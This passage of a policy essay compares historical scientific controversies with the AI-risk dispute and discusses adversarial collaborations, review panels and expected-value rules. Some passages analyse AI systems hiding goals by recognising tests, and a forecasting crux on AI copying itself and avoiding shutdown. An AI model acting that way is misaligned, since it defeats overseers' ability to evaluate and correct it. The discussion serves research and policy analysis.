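The positivist approach, which Bloor's side called the sociology of error, is hard to apply to AI because there is no agreed scientific verdict to start from. In 2009 a positivist would have studied the psychology of the few people who were worried, but a positivist today who started from the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio would study the sceptics.

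Researchers who take the group politics approach treat a dispute as a contest between organisations for money, votes and publicity. They would notice the phone calls that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks made to President Trump, and the donors behind safety campaigns. But they would learn little about whether developers can control a superintelligent system.

Constructivists study how scientists come to treat a claim as a fact, and they apply the symmetry principle to both sides. In the AI case, they might examine how researchers decide which test results count as signs of danger, or whether running a model inside a company counts as deploying it. Scholars who take the social structural approach explain disputes through class, the state, patriarchy or the professions. They would notice that a few companies own most of the computing power, and might ask why so many proposals from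 both sides would leave that ownership unchanged.

Each approach has its own idea of how a dispute ends. If Congress passed a licensing law and the lobbying stopped, someone who studies group politics could call the AI dispute closed, but a positivist would still want to know who was right. Martin and Richards recommend combining the approaches. Vallverdú teases them for choosing the middle way, like Aristotle, but their advice is sensible for a policymaker, who needs to know both who is pushing for a rule and whether the science supports it.

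### When nobody knows the right result

Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves shows why it can be hard to end a dispute by experiment. Einstein's theory predicts that violent events in space send out ripples that very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber hung large aluminium bars in Maryland and near Chicago and looked for tiny vibrations that occurred in both places at the same moment. He reported some in 1969. Other physicists built their own bars and mostly found nothing.

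To treat those failures as evidence against Weber, physicists had to know that the new detectors worked. A working detector finds gravitational waves if any are strong enough to detect, but physicists disagreed about whether any were. They therefore could not tell whether Weber's detector or the new ones were faulty without first deciding whether he was right. Harry Collins called this circle the "experimenter's regress".

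Collins had earlier studied physicists learning to build a new kind of laser. He recalls in *Science as Craftwork with Integrity* (Mills and Collins, 2021) that people who had only read about the laser mostly couldn't make one work, and needed to spend time with someone who had. But a physicist who built a bad laser could at least tell, because it didn't produce a beam, while Weber and his critics had no such sign of whether their detectors worked.

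Physicists calibrated their detectors by giving the bars small electrical pushes of known strength and checking whether the detectors registered them. Weber's method of processing the data was much worse at finding these pushes than his critics' method. He could reply that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, so a method that was good at finding electrical pushes might be bad at finding waves. Collins thinks that once Weber agreed to the calibration, he had accepted an assumption that favoured his critics.

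The dispute closed by about 1975 anyway. Weber had reported that his detector and one run by a physicist in Rochester picked up signals at the same moments, but the two laboratories had recorded their times in different time zones, so the matching signals were hours apart. Weber's method had therefore found a pattern that gravitational waves couldn't have caused. Waves as strong as he claimed would also have required the galaxy to use up its mass at an implausible rate. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, built a detector, found nothing and attacked Weber's claims bluntly at conferences. Collins gives Garwin's campaign much of the credit for turning separate doubts into an open consensus, while Allan Franklin, whose reply to Collins appears above, gives more credit to the evidence.

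The time-zone error is the most persuasive of these reasons, because it let physicists test Weber's method without knowing whether gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. LIGO, a much more sensitive pair of detectors, found such waves in 2015. Its managers had sometimes planted false signals in the data without telling the analysts, to see whether they would notice.

### Continental drift

The argument over continental drift ended more decisively. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and the same fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists, particularly in the United States, rejected the idea. They explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, and some dismissed Wegener as an outsider.

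Their best objection was that nothing could push a continent through the solid ocean floor. Wegener had suggested forces connected with the tides and the Earth's rotation, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that they were far too weak. Jeffreys was right about those forces, so Wegener's explanation was wrong, but the continents might still have moved for some other reason.

Evidence from the sea floor ended the dispute. By the early 1960s, some geologists thought that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards on both sides. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and molten rock records the field's direction as it cools. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out that, if the floor is spreading, there should be mirror-image magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge, with widths that depend on the time between reversals. The last reversal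 was about 780,000 years ago, so if the floor moves away from a ridge at 4 centimetres a year, the edge of the first stripe should be about 31 kilometres from the ridge.

In 1966 researchers found an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern in measurements a ship had taken across a ridge in the South Pacific. Sunken land bridges couldn't explain it. Earthquake records soon added independent support by showing that the sea floor slid along certain faults in the direction the new theory predicted, opposite to the one geologists had assumed. By about 1970 most geologists accepted that the continents move on large plates. Jeffreys was still objecting when he died in 1989, so a scientific dispute can end without everyone agreeing.

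Agreement was easier because the rival theories predicted different measurements and both sides already trusted the instruments. It also helped that hardly anyone's income or moral beliefs depended on whether the continents had moved, though some geologists had reputations to protect.

### Sociobiology

Moral beliefs were part of the dispute over sociobiology from the start. Edward O. Wilson, a biologist at Harvard, published *Sociobiology* in 1975. Most of the book explains the social behaviour of animals by natural selection, but the last chapter applies the same approach to humans. That November a group that included his Harvard colleagues Richard Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould published a letter connecting theories of this kind with eugenics laws and the Nazi gas chambers. In 1978 protesters at a scientific meeting poured water over Wilson's head.

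The sociologist Ullica Segerstråle followed the dispute for 25 years and described it in *Defenders of the Truth* (2000). She argues that both Wilson and his critics had scientific concerns as well as moral or political ones. Wilson hoped that biology could give ethics a firmer basis than religion. Lewontin, one of his critics, thought it was bad science to speculate about genes for human behaviour without identifying any, whereas Wilson was happy to start with a plausible model and improve it later.

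Segerstråle argues that each side's moral and scientific views supported each other. The critics expected a politically dangerous theory to be scientifically bad as well, and read Wilson's book looking for errors. This helps explain why more data didn't end the argument. Someone who fears that people will use a theory to justify inequality has good reason to demand more evidence for it. Two scientists can then agree about everything in a study and still disagree about whether it is enough evidence to accept the theory.

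*Strategic science translation in emerging science*, which examines disputes over genetically modified crops and bisphenol A, also concludes that a mixture of scientific, ethical, cultural and policy questions can prevent a dispute from truly ending. But the mixture was stronger in some parts of sociobiology than in others. Biologists now routinely use its methods to study animals, while its application to people, which continued under the name of evolutionary psychology, still has committed supporters and opponents.

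### Fluoridation

In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its drinking water to prevent tooth decay. The US Public Health Service endorsed the practice in 1950, but many towns voted against it. Some opponents called it a communist plot, while others worried about health risks or objected to medicating people without their consent.

Dozens of social scientists then studied the opponents. Scott and colleagues report that almost all of these researchers assumed fluoridation was scientifically correct and hardly mentioned the evidence critics raised. They attributed the opposition to irrationality, alienation or confusion, and some found that opponents tended to be older, more conservative and less educated. Several wrote to help the supporters win, and one 1965 article, "How to lose a fluoridation referendum", gave them advice.

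Even if every finding about the opponents was accurate, interviews with voters could not show whether fluoride was safe, because that depends on the dose. In 2015 the government lowered its recommended concentration to 0.7 milligrams per litre, from a range of 0.7 to 1.2, mainly because too much fluoride leaves marks on children's teeth.

*Computational Controversy* (2017) notes that controversies often "flare up and die down", and the one over fluoride flared up again in 2024. That August the US National Toxicology Program, which reviews evidence on hazardous substances, published a review of fluoride and children's intelligence. It concluded with moderate confidence that exposure equivalent to drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. Of the 19 studies it considered high quality, 18 found such an association.

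The review supports concern about places where the water naturally contains a lot of fluoride, where nearly two million Americans live. It doesn't show that fluoridated water lowers IQ. The reviewers said they had too little data to tell whether 0.7 milligrams per litre has any effect, and the studies they relied on came from other countries, such as China, Mexico and Canada.

A month later Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled under the law on toxic chemicals that fluoridation at the recommended level posed an "unreasonable risk" to children, and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to respond. Chen wrote that he was not concluding with certainty that fluoridated water harms people. His reasoning depended on the safety margin. The EPA normally wants a hazardous dose to be at least ten times what people receive. Even if harm began only at 4 milligrams per litre, the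 margin at the recommended 0.7 would be less than six. Someone can therefore accept the ruling and still think fluoridated water is probably harmless. The EPA appealed in January 2025.

Utah and Florida banned fluoridation that spring, and supporters of both laws relied heavily on the argument that people should choose what they take. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long opposed fluoridation, said he would tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stop recommending it. The EPA began a new review of the evidence and published a plan for it in January 2026. These decisions show that opponents had gained political power, but they are not evidence about IQ. In November 2025 the sociologist John Robert Warren and his co-authors published a study of a large sample of Americans who were in high school in 1980. Those who grew up with recommended levels of fluoride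 did slightly better on school tests than those who did not. School tests aren't the same as IQ tests, and the researchers had to estimate exposure from where people lived, but the result counts against a large harm at that level.

The benefit of fluoridation is also less certain than it was. A 2024 Cochrane review estimated that it now prevents an average of about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth per child. The effect is probably this small because most children use fluoride toothpaste. A town council could reasonably decide either way on that evidence, depending on how it weighs free dental protection for poor children against a small possible risk and the lack of individual consent.

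The people who opposed fluoridated water in the 1950s have not turned out to be right, but it was always reasonable to ask how much fluoride is too much. Supporters who treated that question as a sign of something wrong with the person asking were badly prepared when better studies appeared.

### Measuring consensus from citations

Before treating critics as people who reject settled science, a policymaker has to know whether the science is settled. It isn't enough for someone to announce a consensus. The New Atlantis' *Manufacturing Consensus* argues that people invoked consensus to stifle public debate during the lab-leak dispute. Asking experts doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone has to choose the experts.

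In the 2010 paper *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a measure of scientific consensus that needs no expert judgment. They treat the papers on a question as a network in which each citation links two papers. A computer program sorts the papers into clusters whose papers mostly cite one another. Shwed and Bearman then measure how important the divisions between clusters are to the whole network, and find that these divisions matter less as scientists reach agreement.

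The underlying statistic, modularity, is the share of citations that stay inside the clusters minus the share expected by chance. Suppose a field has two clusters of equal size, so chance would keep half of the citations inside. If 90% stay inside, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If only 50% do, it is zero, and the division no longer appears in the network.

Shwed and Bearman tested the measure on questions with accepted answers, such as whether smoking causes cancer (it does) and whether coffee does (it doesn't). Their later article, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), describes three patterns. Research on climate change followed a spiral, in which scientists quickly settled one question and moved on to new ones. Smoking research in the 1950s kept cycling back to the same questions. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat because scientists who already agreed kept publishing replies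 to critics outside the field, so the number of papers alone would have made that question look open.

The most serious objection came from Jeroen Bruggeman and two co-authors, who pointed out that the measure doesn't distinguish between citing a paper to support it and citing it to attack it. In the example above, if two hostile camps each used half of their citations to attack the other, the modularity would be zero, the same as if they agreed. Shwed and Bearman answered that their critics had misunderstood the role of the clusters, and that labelling citations as positive or negative would require expertise, which would bring back the bias they were trying to avoid. That is a fair defence of their aim, but the measure still can't separate support from attack.

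Reading citations automatically also has problems. *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (2021) identified disagreement by the wording around each citation. Some of the papers that appeared to contain the most disagreement were just about debate as a topic, including one on how much students enjoy debating.

Clusters can also form because researchers specialise. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in two HIV/AIDS journals generally rose between 1988 and 2008. Virologists and social scientists were probably reading different papers, but that doesn't mean they had begun to disagree about what causes AIDS. Modularity fell sharply after the journals started labelling articles by discipline, although such labels aren't evidence of whether scientists agree.

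The measure would also work less well for AI risk, because much of the argument takes place in blog posts, forums and company reports that citation databases often leave out. A low score could also mean that hardly anyone was studying the question, as in 2009. A consensus among specialists may not spread beyond them. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (2017) measured disagreement separately in different populations and found that climate change was contentious among the American public but not among scientists.

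### Which parts of the AI dispute can close?

These cases suggest five conditions that make it easier for a dispute to close:

- The two sides predict different results, and someone can carry out the test.
- They agree beforehand on what counts as a good test.
- People can answer the factual question without first settling a moral one.
- Both sides trust some institution to judge the evidence.
- Nobody has to give up their friends or their politics to change their mind.

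The dispute over continental drift met all five conditions reasonably well. The fluoridation dispute met few of them after its first decade, and the one over human sociobiology fails mainly on shared standards and separable values. The conditions come from a handful of famous cases, so they are a rough guide and can't predict how long a dispute will last.

The catastrophic-risk claim has no single answer on any of them because it combines very different questions. The table gives a judgment for each.

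| Question | Can evidence settle it? | Most likely ending |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI systems do? | Yes, often within a year or two | Sound argument, one ability at a time |
| Could a system seize computers or infrastructure? | Yes, for a particular system and network | Sound argument, but each new model reopens it |
| How fast will organisations hand decisions to AI? | Yes, over several years | Consensus as the figures accumulate |
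| Can developers control a system's goals? | Partly, because of the experimenter's regress | Consensus, if both sides come to trust the same tests |
| Would losing control lead to extinction? | Only some of the steps | None in sight |
| Will companies and governments act in time? | Mostly afterwards | Natural death or continued argument |
| How much risk is acceptable? | No | A vote, a law or a negotiated agreement |

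Disputes about what AI systems can do are already ending. For example, GPT-3 couldn't count the trophies on a table, but GPT-4 could. People can prolong such a dispute by changing the definition of intelligence, but it's hard to do that without others noticing.

Control is harder because of the problem that Weber's critics had. Suppose a company tests whether its new model has hidden goals and finds none. Either the model has no such goals or the test can't detect them, perhaps because the model recognises that it is being tested. To tell which, the researchers would already need to know the model's goals. They can train a model to have a secret goal and check whether a colleague's test finds it, much as physicists calibrate a gravitational-wave detector. But a critic can reply, as Weber could, that a planted goal may look different from one that developed by accident. Someone who thinks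 AI is dangerous can reasonably use this objection to reject a reassuring result, as can a sceptic faced with an alarming demonstration in a model that researchers deliberately corrupted.

The feared event can't settle the dispute over extinction from AI, as it could in the historical disputes. Epidemiologists counted deaths from lung cancer, and engineers learned something about the chance of a core melting from the accident at Three Mile Island. If AI killed everyone, the warnings would have been right, but nobody would be left to learn from it. If it doesn't, the warnings could still have been reasonable, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

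Preventing a disaster doesn't settle the matter either. In the late 1990s companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might have failed when the year changed to 2000. Very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been exaggerated, and the quiet New Year fitted both views. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, the same argument will probably start again. Engineers could at least test for the Year 2000 problem by setting a computer's clock forward. Researchers can run similar tests for some steps towards an AI catastrophe, such as breaking into a copy of a power company's network, but not for the whole sequence.

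How much risk to accept is a question of values, so more research won't settle it. Disagreement about it could still prevent agreement on the factual questions, as the moral argument did in sociobiology. A person who thinks that even a 1% chance of extinction is intolerable will want strong proof that a system is safe, while one who expects AI to cure cancer will want strong proof that it is dangerous. They can agree on what a test found and disagree about whether it is enough. It helps if they say before they see the result how much evidence they would require and why.

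The AI dispute also has no institution that both sides trust. The reactor dispute had a review committee with members from both sides, and the regulator acted on the committee's findings. Many critics of AI risk arguments think the independent evaluators are too close to the safety movement, while some safety campaigners think the evaluators are too close to the companies. Few people on either side would accept a company's own report as final.

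The AI dispute is less tied to identity than the fluoridation dispute was. When Martin studied fluoridation, he found that people's opinions tended to go together. Those who thought fluoride prevented decay also tended to think that it was completely safe and that adding it to everyone's water was ethical, while opponents disagreed on all three points. These questions are logically separate, since someone could believe that fluoride protects teeth and that governments shouldn't put it in the water.

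Opinions about AI remain more mixed. Many investors on the technology right expect very rapid progress and little danger. Gary Marcus rejects the extinction forecast but worries about the harm AI is doing now. So a person can change their mind about one question without joining the other side. Survey researchers could track whether that remains true. If people's answers about how fast AI is improving start to depend on how they vote, even the questions that evidence could settle will become much harder to resolve.

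## Testing disagreements with critics and deciding before they are settled

A dispute is easier to settle when the two sides predict different results and agree beforehand on a fair test. Opponents can try to arrange this through an adversarial collaboration, a study they design together after agreeing which results would support each side. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with the term.

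### How an adversarial collaboration works

An adversarial collaboration has four main steps, and a neutral moderator often runs them:

1. Choose people who really disagree, who can describe the other side's view fairly, and whom their own camp will listen to afterwards.
2. Agree on the cruxes. A crux is a question on which the two sides differ and whose answer would change the conclusion of at least one of them.
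3. Before anyone sees a result, write down what to measure, by what date, who will judge it, and how far each side would change its mind.
4. Publish the results together, and let each side write its own conclusion.

Every step can go wrong. Organisers may pick agreeable people whose camps then disown them. Participants may choose a question because it is easy to measure, even though the answer would change nobody's mind. Anthony Watts and Richard Muller failed at the third step because they hadn't agreed on the method before Watts promised to accept Berkeley Earth's results. At the fourth step, a joint conclusion may include only what everyone is willing to sign, so separate conclusions are better.

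A collaboration can also go well at every step and still leave people about as far apart as they were.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. AI specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely after its tournament the year before, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) investigates why the disagreement persisted.

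The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended or approved many of them.

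For eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four.

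The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. This definition is much narrower than the catastrophic-risk claim.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
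| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussion probably had even less effect than these numbers suggest, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The narrow definition doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

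### Why the two groups stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had failed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an argument on the concerned group's own list, that human survival requires many things to go right.

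The researchers also gave the sceptics extra preparation that the concerned group did not get. They asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk and arranged three question sessions for them with people who work on it. So the study is good evidence that sceptics can hear the case for concern at length and remain sceptical, but weaker evidence of what safety researchers would think after 80 hours with their critics.

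The groups' long-term expectations differed much more than their short-term ones. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, which matters a lot to anyone deciding what to do this decade.

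They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

One commenter on the institute's summary thought the result should worry the concerned group. If a complicated argument can't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, he wrote, it probably isn't good enough to rely on. His point has some merit, but those records come mostly from questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody knows how well the skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

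### Why the best crux did so little

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theory had. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

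Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Let C be the event that the crux turns out "yes" and U the catastrophe. A consistent forecaster's probabilities have to satisfy:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

Today's forecast is thus the average of the forecasts the person might hold after learning the answer. Suppose a sceptic puts U at 0.1% and says that a "yes" would raise this to 1%. She can't give "yes" more than a 10% chance, because the first term alone would then be more than 0.1%. Someone with a very low forecast can expect either small changes or large but unlikely ones, and this isn't a sign of stubbornness.

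The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to the demonstration the sceptics had asked for. It doesn't settle the crux, which was whether an evaluator would find that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute could easily ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and see whether the sceptics have changed theirs.

The two groups also had mostly different cruxes. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI systems harmfully seeking power. Evidence that settled one group's question could therefore leave the other group's views unchanged. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, though often debated, were weak cruxes for both.

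Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. That might be deference, or a sensible guess that trusted colleagues would change their views only if they had seen something new. Either way, it is a good reason for a collaboration to include people whom their own side respects.

The team later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The original subtitle included "the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration", but the new one mentions only its "limits".

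### What has happened since

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a two-day workshop that included authors from both "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology". They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Three "AI 2027" authors and both "AI as Normal Technology" authors then wrote a joint statement with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together and wrote the first draft. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

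The statement has 11 points of agreement. Both camps think AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do almost everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agree that if this arrives within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all. They write that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling critical systems on its own. They want independent audits, better protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise inside governments. They agree that an AI system rapidly improving itself in secret would be dangerous.

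The two camps still disagree about when strong AGI will come. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon. The camps also disagree about whether other controls would hold if alignment failed in a system far more capable than people.

The result fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that short-term expectations explain little of the dispute. It also shows that opponents can agree on useful rules without agreeing on a forecast. But predictions that both sides accept can still be wrong. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Yet in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The "AI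 2027" authors had accepted this group of predictions "only barely", so the miss counts somewhat more against the other side. Both camps said they were working on measures to tell their two futures apart, which would be more useful than another list of agreements.

The MIT survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, and their choices varied widely. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, only about twice the 12.5% that random choice would produce. At RAND, an American research organisation, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*.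 They start from what they think any good outcome needs, including enough stability between rival powers for people to build a way of living with AI. This could help opponents plan together, but it doesn't test who is right.

### Debates, paid critics and mixed panels

An adversarial collaboration takes months and suits a narrow question. An open debate takes an evening and reaches far more people, but it rewards quick replies and put-downs, which is why Steven Pinker declined one. A written exchange is usually better, because each side has to quote the other and readers can check the quotations.

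Organisations can also pay people to find faults in a system or an argument, as software companies pay hackers to find bugs. This is called red-teaming. The critics don't have to believe the opposite conclusion, and everyone knows their motive. But whoever pays chooses the target and can suppress the findings, so a company that wants outsiders to believe its safety case should agree, before the critics start, to let them publish. Paying per fault will produce a long list of trivial ones, so it is better to pay for faults that an independent judge considers serious.

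Review panels are slower, but they can weigh a whole body of evidence. The Lewis committee on reactor safety worked well partly because it included both a public critic of the study and someone from the electricity industry. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, had a similar mix of contributors. Kapoor was in the writing group, Narayanan was a senior adviser alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and AI companies and civil society groups reviewed drafts. Such a panel can say what the evidence supports and where it is lacking. It doesn't normally run the experiment that would settle a crux, but it could name the crux and ask opponents to test it.

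### When more research prolongs a dispute

Legislators often have to act "before the scientific dust has settled" because, as Collins and Evans point out, political decisions come faster than scientific consensus. The obvious compromise is to commission more research and decide a little later.

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that trying to settle a dispute with more research often backfires. A complicated problem produces far more facts than anyone can combine into one picture. Each side can choose sound facts that fit its values, and new research gives both sides more to choose from. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".

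One of his cases is a plan to measure ocean warming by sending sound over long distances underwater. Biologists feared the sound would harm whales. The National Research Council reviewed the question and could neither confirm nor rule out harm. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their objections. Something similar can happen with AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with added safeguards. Two officials could cite the same tests, one to argue that this was reckless and the other that it was overcautious.

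Sarewitz also thinks that a scientist's discipline works like a conflict of interest that nobody can remove. When two researchers reported finding genes from modified corn in native Mexican varieties, a genetic engineer called the work worthless because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studies how genes spread saw the same faults but thought part of the paper was well supported. Their training could lead them to those views without any bribe. Among people who study AI, security engineers learn to look for the one attack that works, while economists learn to look for whatever slows adoption.

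Sarewitz's solution is to settle values first, through politics. In the 2000 presidential election, the official margin in Florida was 537 votes, and officials left more than 175,000 unclear ballots uncounted. An unofficial recount for a newspaper found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots were considered valid. Courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and Sarewitz doubts that a team of experts could have done it as quickly or with as much public acceptance.

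Sarewitz is right that Florida couldn't have decided what a valid vote was by counting more. But some facts do decide policy, because people who want the same thing disagree about how to get it. Once trials had shown that AZT prevents many babies from catching HIV, a government that wanted fewer infected babies had a strong reason to provide it. Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) concede in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg* that acknowledging the mix of facts and values "does not get us very far toward practical alternatives".

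The AI dispute seems to involve a good deal of factual disagreement. Truong, Puranam and Koçak, in *Why They Disagree* (2025), analysed the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists on a popular podcast and found that the two sides differed mainly about causes and forecasts, and less about morals. They interpreted the Forecasting Research Institute's study the same way. One sceptic in that study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." However, podcast guests and paid forecasters may share more values than legislators do.

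An official can check this by asking each side what it would recommend if the other side's facts were true. If a critic says, "I'd support the rule if I thought the chance was 5%," it is worth gathering evidence about the probability. A critic who would oppose the rule at any probability has a different objection, which no experiment will resolve.

### A decision under disagreement

Sometimes an agency can act sensibly without deciding which camp is right. Suppose a rule would cost a billion dollars and reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster by a fifth. If the chance of the disaster is *p*, the rule saves an average of 0.2 × *p* × 1,000 billion dollars, or 200*p* billion. That is more than the rule costs if *p* is above 0.5%.

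One camp says that *p* is 20%, so the rule saves 40 units. The other says 0.1%, so the rule saves only 0.2 units and isn't worth having. Let *w* be the probability that the agency gives to the first camp being right. Then:

p = 0.20w + 0.001(1 − w) = 0.001 + 0.199w

This exceeds 0.005 when *w* exceeds 0.004/0.199, or about 2%, so an official who is 95% sure that the worried camp is wrong should still adopt the rule. The two figures are invented, but they are close to the final medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

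The easiest objection is that people also dispute the costs. David Sacks would say that the rule hands an advantage to China, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a drastic rule does serious harm if AI turns out to be normal. The 20% reduction is a guess too, and it gets much less attention than the probability of disaster. Small changes to these numbers matter a lot:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability | Weight needed on the 20% camp |
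|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2% |
| The rule costs 5 units | 2.5% | 12% |
| The rule removes only 2% of the chance | 5% | 25% |
| The rule costs 10 units and removes 2% | 50% | No weight is enough |
| The disaster would cost 10,000 units | 0.05% | None, since the rule pays even at 0.1% |

A cheap rule that clearly works can be justified even if people agree very little about the danger. An expensive rule with doubtful effects may not be worth its cost even on the risk estimates of people worried about AI, so critics who dislike a rule may do better to question its effectiveness than to argue about the risk of extinction.

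The probabilities are also invented, and *w* adds another invented number. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, which a single probability hides. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET suggests reporting both the lower and upper bounds, which it calls belief and plausibility. If an agency can say only that *p* is between 0.1% and 20%, the range includes the break-even point of 0.5%, so the calculation doesn't settle the decision.

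In that case the agency can look for measures that would be useful whoever is right. *AI preparedness*, a report from the European think tank CFG, identifies 20 policy options that did well in all five of its AI scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend resilience, the ability to react quickly to harms that nobody predicted. But a measure everyone likes may be too weak for the worst case. For example, a new reporting rule won't stop a superintelligent system if someone builds one.

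The most troubling objection is that the method gives power to whoever names the largest loss. If someone says that a disaster would mean a loss of a billion units, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 200 million, and no official can show that the true chance is lower. Opponents of a rule can do the same by saying that it would raise the chance of some other 1,000-unit disaster, such as domination by a hostile state, by 5 percentage points. That adds 50 units to the rule's expected losses, more than the 40 units that even the worried camp expects it to save.

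An agency can limit this by treating both kinds of claim alike. Anyone who names an enormous loss should have to explain, step by step, how it would come about, and specialists should check the explanation. The agency should also compare the rule with other uses of the same money, because it can't afford to act on every frightening story. But how many units to assign to human extinction is a value judgment, and elected politicians should make it openly instead of leaving it to the analysts who build the spreadsheet.

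### Procedures an agency can adopt

Every witness should make the same disclosures, whether they work for a chip maker, a safety charity or a university. These should cover salary, shares, grants and any job the witness is negotiating for. Panels need this as much as hearings do. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. When it appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. After the panel's first report in July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel still hadn't explained how it secures its independence. Publishing every member's interests would answer part of that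 complaint.

Before deciding, the agency should also write down the strongest objections to its plan and answer them in public. It can ask the objectors to approve the wording so that it doesn't answer a weaker version. Five or six objections are probably enough if the agency picks those that would change the decision, such as doubts about the 20% reduction in the example.

Recording dissent well is harder. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. When the advisory panel couldn't agree, the chair made the final decision, and panel members could have their differing views noted in footnotes or an appendix. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no such appendix. Bengio and colleagues write in the introduction that "contributors differ on some points", and a disclaimer adds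 that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor, but a legislator can't learn from either remark which contributors disagree with which claims.

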